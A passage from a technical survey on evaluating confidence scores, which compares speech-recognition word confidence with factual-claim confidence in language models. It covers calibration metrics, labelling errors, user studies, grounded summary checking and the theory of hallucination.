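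Raising t lowers the first rate and raises the second. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, the value of both rates when they are equal, as a summary. The noise test by Laptev and Ginsburg used one point on such a curve, fixing false rejections at 5% and counting how many invented words the system caught.

*Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) points out that the equal error rate and the AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so neither measures calibration.

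### Normalised cross-entropy

Normalised cross-entropy responds to both the order of the scores and their values. It compares the scores with a constant score equal to the share of correct words, p:

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

C = −(1/N) × [Σ log₂ c(w) over correct words + Σ log₂(1 − c(w)) over wrong words]

NCE = (H − C) / H

Here c(w) is the confidence in word w and N is the number of words. H is the average penalty for the constant score, and C is the average penalty for the actual scores. Perfect scores give 1, the constant score gives 0, and misleading scores give negative values with no lower limit.

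Suppose a recogniser outputs ten words, eight of them correct. It gives each correct word a confidence of 0.9 and each wrong word 0.4.

1. The constant score would be 0.8, so H = 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722.
2. Each correct word has a penalty of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152, and each wrong word has −log₂ 0.6 = 0.737. The average is C = (8 × 0.152 + 2 × 0.737) / 10 = 0.269.
3. NCE = (0.722 − 0.269) / 0.722 = 0.63.

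If the confidence in one wrong word rises from 0.4 to 0.99, its penalty becomes −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64, C rises to 0.860, and NCE falls to −0.19. By this measure the scores are now worse than giving every word 0.8, although only one of the ten scores changed.

If the wrong word had a confidence of exactly 1, its penalty would be infinite. Wessel and colleagues objected to this and reported the confidence error rate instead. *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that NIST's scoring program replaces 1 with 0.9999999 and 0 with 0.0000001. In the example, this changes the measure from minus infinity to −2.49, which still depends mostly on one word and the replacement value. One such word has less effect in larger tests. With 10,000 words and the same share correct, it lowers the measure by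 about 0.003, but a hundred such words lower it by 0.31, from 0.63 to 0.32.

Several other measures react quite differently to the same change. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct word and 0 for a wrong one. Weintraub and colleagues used it in 1997 under the name mean square error. The table also includes the average and largest calibration gaps, computed over ten confidence ranges of equal width, the highest from 0.9 to 1.

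| Measure | Both wrong words at 0.4 | One wrong word at 0.99 | Constant score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised cross-entropy (higher is better) | 0.63 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Confidence error rate, cut-off 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| AUROC | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Average calibration gap | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Worst calibration gap | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

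The average calibration gap shrinks when the recogniser becomes almost certain of a wrong word. The recogniser had slightly underrated the correct words it scored at 0.9, and overrating the wrong word in the same range cancels most of that error. The Brier score gets worse but stays better than the constant score's, because no squared difference can exceed 1.

Speech researchers kept normalised cross-entropy despite the objection. One reason, given in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020), is that two estimators can have the same area under the curve but different cross-entropies. Another is that the logarithmic penalty, like the squared difference, rewards accurate confidence. If a word has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is smallest at a confidence of exactly 0.7, so an estimator cannot improve its expected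 score by overstating or understating its confidence. A heavy penalty for confident errors is also reasonable when a reader will act on them. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) uses the measure alongside the calibration gap because it falls more sharply when a few wrong words have very high scores.

However, informative scores can have a negative normalised cross-entropy. Suppose 99 of 100 words are correct, and an estimator gives each correct word a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. These scores separate the correct words from the wrong one perfectly, but their normalised cross-entropy is −0.88, because 0.9 is far too low for words that are always right. This is probably what Laptev and Ginsburg have in mind when they complain that the measure favours overconfident methods if the recogniser makes few errors.

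### Average and worst calibration gaps

The calibration gaps quoted in earlier sections are mostly expected calibration errors. The method sorts items into K ranges of confidence, called bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct items:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

MCE = maxₖ |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of items in bin k. The maximum calibration error, MCE, is the gap in the worst bin.

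Because the ECE weights each bin by its size, good calibration on many easy claims can hide poor calibration on a few hard ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims. It gives 950 easy ones a score of 0.97, and 97% of them are true. It gives 50 hard ones a score of 0.90, and half of them are true. The scores for the hard claims are off by 0.40, but those claims are only 5% of the total, so the ECE is 0.02. Despite the low ECE, the scores would badly mislead a reader checking one of the hard claims.

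Jia and Van hamme emphasise the maximum error because they care about small groups of badly scored words. But the maximum depends on where the bins begin and end. If one bin covers 0.9 to 1, the easy and hard claims above fall into it together and the maximum error drops from 0.40 to 0.02. If the bins are very narrow, one holding only three words can have a large error by chance. Jia and Van hamme use adaptive binning, which sets the number and width of the bins from the data.

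### Comparing systems with different error rates

Every measure so far depends partly on how often the system is right. Kemp and Schaaf, in *Estimating Confidence Using Word Lattices*, tested their estimator on German conversations about arranging meetings. Labelling every word as correct gave an error rate of 14.7%, and their best estimator cut it by 36%, to 9.4%. The estimator of Weintraub and colleagues was wrong about three times as often on Switchboard as Kemp and Schaaf's was on the German conversations, but it cut a much higher baseline error rate by 43%.

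Gillick and colleagues had the same problem when they measured confidence scores by the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true outcomes. A constant score on newspaper sentences did better on this measure than a score using all five of their predictors did on Switchboard. They wrote that a likelihood measure cannot easily separate the quality of the recogniser from the quality of its confidence scores.

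Subtracting the baseline or dividing by it helps, as normalised cross-entropy does with H, but it doesn't make the tests equally hard. Laptev and Ginsburg added noise to audiobooks and found that their scores then detected errors better. The recogniser made more mistakes, but its predictions were also less certain when they were wrong. An estimator can therefore look better simply because its test recordings were worse.

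The choice of target also affects the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the selected items are of the wanted kind at each cut-off. On clean audiobooks, Laptev and Ginsburg compared the product of the highest probabilities with the average Tsallis entropy score. The areas were 99.4 and 99.6 when the target was correct words, but 14.6 and 36.5 when the target was wrong words. Because most words are right, picking words at random would give an area close to 100 for correct words and only a few points for wrong ones.

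Weintraub and colleagues proposed a joint measure for comparing whole systems. It adds the confidence of every correct word, subtracts the confidence of every wrong word, and divides by the number of words. For a word with confidence c and probability p of being right, the expected contribution is (2p − 1) × c. This is largest at c = 1 when p is above one half and at c = 0 when it is below, so the best score for a word that is 51% likely to be right is full confidence. They found that they could raise the measure by turning their well-calibrated scores into hard yes-or-no labels. The measure suits a system that only accepts or rejects words, but it would be a bad target for scores that people read.

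### How words get their labels

All of these measures require knowing which items are correct. For speech, a program aligns the transcript with a human reference using as few insertions, deletions and substitutions as possible. If the speaker said "opened in nineteen thirty seven" and the recogniser wrote "opened nineteen thirty seventy seven", the alignment marks "opened", "nineteen", "thirty" and "seven" as correct and "seventy" as an insertion, which counts as wrong.

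The alignment can mislabel words near an error, particularly repeated words. Weintraub and colleagues use a stricter rule that also requires the times to match. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, used alignment alone and expected mislabeled words to matter little because they had almost 400,000 words.

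The missing "in" gets no score because the transcript has no word to attach one to. Kuhn and colleagues dropped 7,489 deleted words from their evaluation, about 2% of aligned pairs. Jia and Van hamme, Laptev and Ginsburg, and Gillick and colleagues also left deletions out.

Gillick and colleagues note that the share of correct words is not one minus the word error rate, which also counts dropped words. A recogniser that drops ten words out of a hundred and gets the rest right has a word error rate of 10%, but every word it writes is correct. A confidence of 1 for every word would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader would get no warning if "not" was missing from a sentence.

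### How claims get theirs

Labelling a claim takes three steps. A program extracts the claim from the text and searches for evidence about it, and then a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the evidence supports it. But the extracted claim can combine two facts, the search can miss the relevant page, and the judge can misread the evidence.

Judges make many more mistakes than word alignment does. The automatic Wikipedia checker of Fadeeva and colleagues had an AUROC of only 72 on their small hand-checked sample, and their main tests used labels from the same kind of checker.

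Such errors limit the results any score can achieve. Suppose that 80% of claims are true, that the judge mislabels 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and that a perfect score gives every true claim 1 and every false claim 0. The judge then marks 74% of claims as true and 26% as false, but almost a third of those marked false are actually true. Measured against these labels, the perfect score has an AUROC of about 83. Results in the 70s for claim scores may therefore be closer to the best measurable result than they look, and small differences between methods could come from the judge's errors.

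Omitted facts are the counterpart of deleted words in speech recognition. A summary of a patient's history can leave out a dangerous allergy even if every claim in it is true and well scored. The usual tests check only the claims in the response, so a model can improve its results by writing less and including only well-known facts. Detecting omissions requires a list of what the answer should have included. In speech recognition, the recording determines that list, but a request for a biography doesn't specify which facts to include.

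### Calibration of claims and of whole answers

With claims labeled true or false, researchers can test calibration at two levels. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a model calibrated at the atomic level if a share β of the claims with confidence β is true. At the response level, they compare the average confidence of the claims in an answer with the share that are true.

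An answer's average confidence can match its share of true claims even when the individual scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose it has ten claims scored 0.9 and ten scored 0.5, and seven claims in each group are true. The average confidence is 0.7, which equals the overall share of true claims, but each score is off by 0.2 from the share in its group. The scores don't help a reader choose which claims to check, because claims in both groups are equally likely to be true.

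Zhang and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024 on long answers about people, general topics and subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and judged each claim using Wikipedia and Google Search. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on biographies.

| Confidence score | ECE for claims | ECE for whole answers | AUROC for claims |
|---|---|---|---|
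| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.100 | 0.056 | 83.1 |
| The same, ignoring samples that omit it | 0.374 | 0.358 | 64.2 |
| Probability of "True", claim shown alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 74.5 |
| Probability of "True", claim shown in context | 0.355 | 0.340 | 74.5 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 71.1 |

The gap was larger for claims than for whole answers in nearly every combination of model, topic and method. Ignoring samples that omit a claim made the results much worse, as it also did in tests by Bouchard and colleagues.

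The results on general topics show that the average gap can be misleading. The stated rating had a much lower ECE than the share of samples (0.035 against 0.085), but the share of samples had a higher AUROC (77.3 against 66.9) and a slightly better Brier score. Most claims on these topics were probably true, so a fairly constant high rating was enough to produce a small gap.

On biographies, the stated rating's ECE fell from 0.415 for the smallest Qwen2 model to 0.114 for the largest, while the ECE of the share of samples stayed near 0.11. Mixing the two scores helped because their errors differ. For Llama-3-8B on biographies, the best mixture lowered the ECE to 0.041 and raised the AUROC to 85.2. Its weights depended on how far the two scores disagreed. A plain weighted average left the ECE at 0.109.

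Scores from samples also depended on where a claim appeared in the answer, and were lowest in the middle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that openings and endings contain general statements, such as that a person is famous, which nearly every sample repeats. These claims are easy to get right and raise the averages, but a reader would want to check the specific dates and jobs in the middle.

### Scores with only a few values

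A score can also be too coarse to use. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To get above 98%, a developer had to reject 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between.

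This affects the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which measures how useful a score is for deciding what to withhold. If A(r) is the share of correct items left after rejecting the fraction r with the lowest scores, then

AUARC = the area under A(r) from r = 0 to r = 1

Random scores give an area equal to the system's overall accuracy, so the area also depends on how often the system is right. By convention, A(1) = 1, although nothing is left at that point.

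With few distinct scores, the curve has few points, and the evaluator has to choose how to interpolate between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, which assumes that accuracy rises gradually. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next real cut-off.

If a score gives every answer the same value and the system is right 65% of the time, the curve has only two points, 0.65 at r = 0 and 1 at r = 1. The area under the straight line between them is 0.825, while the stepwise area is 0.65, the correct value for a useless score. Merdjanovska and colleagues found nearly this effect in real methods. The table gives averages over four text classification datasets.

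| Method | Linear | Rank | Stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of four samples that agree | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence in two guesses, using the higher | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Average stated confidence over samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

The share of samples fell from first to last, and only the token probability, which has many distinct values, stayed the same. Random scores got 0.652, so under linear interpolation the useless constant score above would have beaten every method in the table. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the linear version in the public code of several earlier studies, so some published rankings may be wrong. The result comes from classification, but the same problem could affect factual claims, since a claim checked against four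 samples has only five possible scores.

Their method makes stated confidence more fine-grained by using the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95", it replaces the 9 with the average of all possible first digits, weighted by their probabilities, and does the same for the 5. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct scores from eight to 630. A developer could then exceed 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. Averaged over the four sets, the stepwise area was 0.736, about the same as averaging over samples but with a quarter of the computation.

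### Highlighting doubtful words in transcripts

Good results on these measures don't guarantee that scores help people. To test this with speech transcripts, Kuhn and colleagues first ran nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and chose, for each transcript, the cut-off that best balanced missed errors against false alarms. Even with these cut-offs, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the scores caught between 36% and 64% of the errors. The AUROC was between 68 and 87, so scores can have a respectable AUROC even when about half the warnings are wrong.

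They then asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts, in which about 6% of the words were wrong. Participants edited while the recording played and could not replay it. Each person used three versions of the editor, in varying order. One had no highlighting, one underlined about 4% of the words, and one underlined 13% to 21%.

| Highlighting | Errors removed | Rated usefulness (1 to 7) |
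|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| About 4% of words | 48% | 4.1 |
| 13% to 21% of words | 45% | 3.3 |

The differences in errors removed were not significant. Light highlighting did affect editing, as the odds that someone edited an underlined word were 2.64 times those for other words. Since it did not significantly change the number of errors removed, light highlighting seems to have moved people's attention from some errors to others. Heavy highlighting had no clear effect on which words people edited.

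Of the 16 participants who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they came to ignore it. The light highlighting and no highlighting were about equally popular. Participants worked in real time and may have been too rushed to use the warnings, so the result could differ for someone editing without time pressure. But half the warnings were false and about half the errors were unmarked, so a careful editor would still have to read everything.

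### Showing uncertainty in a chatbot's answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it matters how finely a chatbot's uncertainty is shown. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own yes-or-no answer.

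Four groups of 48 participants saw the same answers, with uncertainty shown differently to each group. One group saw no uncertainty, and one saw a single percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Own confidence (1 to 5) | Correct |
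|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | – | – | 4.09 | 62% |
| Separate arguments | 67% | 32% | 25% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Single words | 73% | – | – | 4.16 | 65% |

A dash means that the group's behaviour did not differ significantly from the first group's. No display made people significantly more accurate or significantly changed how long they took. Shading single words as a warning made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram of arguments made them check less, and one participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. Percentages for the whole answer or for its arguments made people less sure of their own answers without improving those answers.

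The groups also differed in how the scores were made. The word shading came from token probabilities, which mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording, while the other two displays used confidence that the model stated. The effects may therefore come partly from the kind of score, not only from how finely it was shown. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good scores because they wanted to reproduce what current methods give users. They suggest that overconfident scores may be why accuracy did not improve.

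Agreeing with the AI every time would have given 50% accuracy. The people who saw no scores reached 66%, so they could often tell when the answer was wrong. They opened a link to check more than half of the time.

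## What changes when there is no recording to check against

A transcript is correct when its words match the recording. If a speaker wrongly says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933, the correct transcript still gives 1933, and the speaker's mistake should not affect the recogniser's confidence. The recogniser also scores each word after processing the recording, so the score is based on the evidence that determines whether the word is correct.

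In closed-book generation, where a language model writes without a source, a claim is correct when it matches the world. The model has only the prompt, the text it has written so far, and what it learned in training. Its training documents may have been wrong about the subject of the claim or may never have mentioned it.

Grounded generation, where the model writes from a supplied source, lies between transcribing a recording and writing without a source. Liang and colleagues distinguish confidence that an answer is correct from confidence that it is faithful to the supplied text, and note that most research tests confidence scores only against correctness. The distinction doesn't matter for a transcript, which is correct if it is faithful to the recording. But a summary can faithfully repeat a mistake in the article it summarizes.

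### Comparing a word with the sound

Hazen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a recognised word. Several candidates may score almost equally, or even the best candidate may fit the sound badly. A posterior probability can miss a bad fit because it only compares the candidates with one another. To measure fit, the group compared each speech sound in a word with a catch-all model, which describes speech in general. For a speech sound u and a short piece of the recording x, the score is

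c(u | x) = log [ p(x | u) / p(x) ]

Here p(x | u) measures how well the piece fits the model of that sound, and p(x) measures how well it fits the catch-all model. The score is positive when the first fit is better and negative when it is worse. p(x) is the same denominator that decoders leave out, but here it comes from the catch-all model instead of from the rival transcripts.

For the caller whose "Paramus" became "Paris", suppose the catch-all model has a fit of 1, "Paris" has 0.5, and "Hyannis" and "Venice" have 0.01 each (the figures are invented). If the three words are equally likely beforehand, the posterior of "Paris" is 0.5/0.52, or 0.96. Its log ratio to the catch-all model is log 0.5, or −0.69, which shows that "Paris" is a poor match even though it is the best of the three.

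Some recognisers include a filler model in the search, an extra vocabulary entry that stands for any unknown word and competes with the real words. *Error detection in confusion network* (Allauzen, 2007) cites an earlier comparison in which confidence scores detected errors better than filler models did.

Fit alone is weak evidence even in speech, since the acoustic scores in the weather service were barely better than accepting every word.

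### Comparing a summary with its source

Bayes' rule gives another way to write the ratio:

p(x | u) / p(x) = P(u | x) / P(u)

The right-hand side is the probability of a speech sound given the recording, divided by its probability without the recording. A language model can compute the same quantity for text by processing it twice, with and without the source. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, did this for hospital discharge summaries, which tell patients what happened during their stay. For each token they computed

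PMI = log p(token | record, earlier text) − log p(token | earlier text)

where the record is the hospital's long account of the stay. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If a summary mentions artificial tears and the record raises the probability of "tears" from 0.02 to 0.60, the PMI is log 30, or 3.4. If the record leaves the probability of a drug's name at 0.03, the PMI is 0.

The tests used 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the record did not support. These passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the generated ones. Xiao and colleagues ran the summaries through six open models and computed up to 886 features for each token, including the PMI, the share of the model's attention that went to the record, and the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. A classifier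 trained on 80% of the summaries predicted which tokens were unsupported.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for unsupported tokens, in per cent. Random scoring would give about 7 on the doctors' summaries and 2 on the generated ones.

| Model processing the text | Doctors' summaries, best of eight older methods | Doctors' summaries, new method | Generated summaries, best of eight older methods | Generated summaries, new method |
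|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 60.2 | 20.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.9 | 39.3 | 18.3 | 19.4 |

The gains are large for the doctors' summaries and much smaller for the generated ones, which readers of chatbot output encounter more often. None of the older methods was trained on the experts' marks (one was trained to predict another method's scores), so part of the gap comes from the labelled data. The new method needs two passes per summary and took under 20 minutes for 100 summaries, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that sample.

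These results don't show how well the comparison with the record would work by itself. The most consistent single feature was the change in free energy (minus the log of the softmax's denominator) when the record was added. It was among the 20 most useful features in 47 of 48 combinations of model, summaries and feature set, but on average it accounted for only 2.7% of the classifier's total gain. A logistic regression that gave almost no weight to the features comparing results with and without the record still beat all the older methods on the doctors' summaries.

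Another limitation of the comparison is that an "unsupported" claim is absent from the record but not necessarily false. One summary told a patient to continue taking metoprolol and simvastatin at home. The experts marked the medication as unsupported, though the patient may well have been taking both.

A supported token can also have a PMI near zero if the model already expected it. If an article about the Golden Gate Bridge raises the probability of "1937" from 0.95 to 0.99, the PMI is only 0.04. If a record lists 5 mg of one drug and 50 mg of another, it may raise the probability of both numbers, so a summary that swaps them could score well. A summary that repeats a mistake in the record would also look supported.

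### How close grounded text comes to speech

Confidence scoring for grounded text is closer to speech recognition than closed-book scoring is. The evidence is a fixed input that the model has processed, and an expert can mark a passage as unsupported by looking only at that evidence. The ratio of a passage's probability with the evidence to its probability without it carries over almost unchanged from speech. This ratio has no closed-book version because there is no input evidence to remove.

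The scores are much less alike. In speech, plain token probabilities gave AUROCs of about 80 on audiobooks and TED talks without any training on labelled errors. On the clinical summaries, plain token entropy scored between 43 and 54 with two medical models, which is about chance. The medical models were scoring summaries written by others, but that may not explain the gap, because scoring another system's output worked well in the Romanian speech experiment.

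A more likely reason is that a recording determines nearly every word of its transcript and their order, while a hospital record leaves open which facts a summary should mention and how to phrase them. Most of the uncertainty in a summary's tokens comes from those choices. Grounded text should therefore be most like transcribed speech where the summary must copy something exactly, such as a name, a date or a dose.

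### When every sample agrees

When there is no source to check a claim against, the main evidence left is the model's own alternative outputs. In speech recognition, agreement among the alternatives was strong evidence that a word was correct, as Mangu and colleagues showed with the positions in their confusion networks that had only one candidate. On French radio news, Allauzen's recogniser got 17.2% of its output words wrong, but only 4.7% of those with a posterior above 0.95.

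A word with a posterior of 1.0 could still be wrong, because the right word might not be among the alternatives. Even the most accurate path through each of Mangu and colleagues' lattices would have left 9.5% of the words wrong. Allauzen trained an estimator to find the errors among words with posteriors above 0.95, but it did no better than trusting them all.

Agreement among a language model's samples is often much weaker evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each multiple-choice medical question eight times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. A smaller check used three Claude models with ten samples per question.

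| System and material | What counts as agreement | Share of cases | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, English telephone calls | Only one candidate | 25% | 3% |
| Recogniser, French radio news | Posterior above 0.95 | 46% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA exam questions | 8 of 8 samples | 59% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro medicine | 8 of 8 samples | 59% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 8 of 8 samples | 55% | 22.3% |
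| Qwen3-8B, MedXpertQA, expert level | 8 of 8 samples | 29% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | At least 40 of 50 | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | At least 8 of 10 | 88% | 36% |

GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 52% of the GPQA questions overall, so agreement among at least 80% of its samples hardly changed the odds of an error. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, and its samples agreed with each other less often.

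These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary factual questions. GPQA is meant to be hard, and Ding notes that some of its official answers look wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a model's repeated answers can also agree on a letter instead of a fact. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 56% of them.

On easier questions, an answer that all samples share is usually right, but the errors that remain are hard to find by sampling. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested leading models on the US law school admission test. All five samples agreed on 92% to 97% of the questions in the official test, and the few errors were the same in all five. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking the majority of five samples corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

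In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured self-consistent errors, where 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer as the model's most likely output, across nine open models of different sizes. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. The table shows the range of AUROCs for telling correct answers from each kind of error, over four models and two question sets.

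| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 65–86 | 46–63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check | 67–85 | 53–75 |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92 | 36–54 |
| Probe trained on another question set | 86–92 | 69–79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 89–95 | 79–88 |

Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so semantic entropy was bound to fail here. The drop in performance for token probabilities is more informative, because the selection did not guarantee it.

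Samples agree on a wrong answer only when that one answer holds most of the probability. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) makes this precise. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and seven wrong answers have 0.10 each, the right one wins. But if a single wrong answer has 0.60, it wins with a score that looks fairly confident. More generally, if the leading wrong answer never has more than 1/L of the wrong answers' total probability, any answer with more than 1/L of the samples' probability must be right.

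On questions where the leading answer was wrong, the median L for the models tested was between 1.33 and 1.50, so one wrong answer typically held about two-thirds to three-quarters of the total probability of the wrong answers. The matching cut-offs are 0.67 to 0.75, but these are too low for the half or so of those questions that had a lower L, and nobody can tell in advance which questions those are.

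Other models can help, because they often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one 9.6% of the time. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimous but marked wrong on six of 198 GPQA problems, and two of those were grading mistakes. On another of the six, all four gave a reaction's energy per mole when the official answer was per gram.

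Models trained on similar text do not make errors independently, however. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the GPQA questions in Ding's comparison, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

For each unanimous answer, Wang and colleagues had the model write search queries for material that might contradict it, retrieved medical documents, and asked the question eight more times with those documents in the prompt. The majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the question set, and for only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to argue the other side without documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, so the documents caused the changes. The test still missed most wrong answers, and its AUROC on MedQA was 64. Combining it with a check of whether the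 eight explanations supported one another raised the AUROC to 69, and adding the average log probability of the tokens raised it to 73.

### Why predicting text well produces false statements

Better training on text does not remove such errors, and some of them have a mathematical explanation. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a theorem about language models that predict text well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and extends it to prompts and to answers of "I don't know".

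The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed implies that about a fifth of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model that matches the distribution of this text must therefore make about a fifth of its birthday statements about such people. It has no way to choose among 365 dates, so nearly all of these statements are false.

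In the 2025 version, the lower bound on the share of false answers is, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With s = 0.20, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%.

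The last term, δ, measures calibration in a different sense from the one used so far. It is the difference between how often the model produces strings to which it gives relatively high probability and how often those strings appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions if δ were larger. So a model can state falsehoods because it is well calibrated as a predictor of text.

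The argument generalizes beyond birthdays. Any language model can serve as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when there are many more possible errors than valid statements and δ is small, the share of false statements the model generates is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 10% of a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be wrong.

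Some errors come from the model's design rather than from a lack of facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of".

Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion of some researchers that false statements are inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would make none, but it would predict text badly, so δ would be large. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the original framework has no notion of truth apart from the documents. The framework counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.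 The 2025 version allows any division of statements into valid and false, but assumes that the training text contains no false ones.

The theorem explains only some of the errors in the previous section. A model that has never seen a birthday should spread its probability over many dates, so its samples will disagree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Low agreement between samples, or low probability on the date's tokens, would flag such an answer. Errors on which all the samples agree must have another cause. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions repeated in the training text and later stages of training as possible causes, but leave the question open.

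### Unknown words and unknown facts

In the "Paramus" example, the recogniser could not produce the correct transcript because its vocabulary had only 2,005 words, so it gave a wrong one. A language model asked for a birthday it has not seen also lacks the right answer and gives another, but it can write any date with its tokens. The correct birthday is therefore always among its possible outputs, with a probability of perhaps 1 in 365.

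The weather service's speech recogniser could compare its words with a recording, which a language model can't do when it states a fact. If a caller said "Paramus" and the recogniser output "Paris", the sound didn't match the word. A quarter of the test utterances were affected by unknown words, partial words or background noise. The word error rate on these was over 50%, compared with 9.9% on the rest, but the acoustic scores reflected the difficulty. When a language model gives a wrong birthday, the date fits the prompt as well as the right one would. The only sign of error is the probability spread over other dates, and there is no such spread when the model is confident in a misconception.

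An answer of "I don't know" can do for a language model what the filler entry does for a recogniser, by giving it something to choose when no other option is good. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for it. On those nine, a guess with even a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so the model should give it. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of −1, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is better. Like the cut-offs for unequal harms, this rule works only with calibrated confidence.

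The remedies differ as well. A developer who learns that callers ask about Paramus can add it to the vocabulary, but facts that appear once or never in the training text are too numerous to add one by one. Supplying a source in the prompt turns the problem back into grounded generation.

### What post-training and reasoning do to the probabilities

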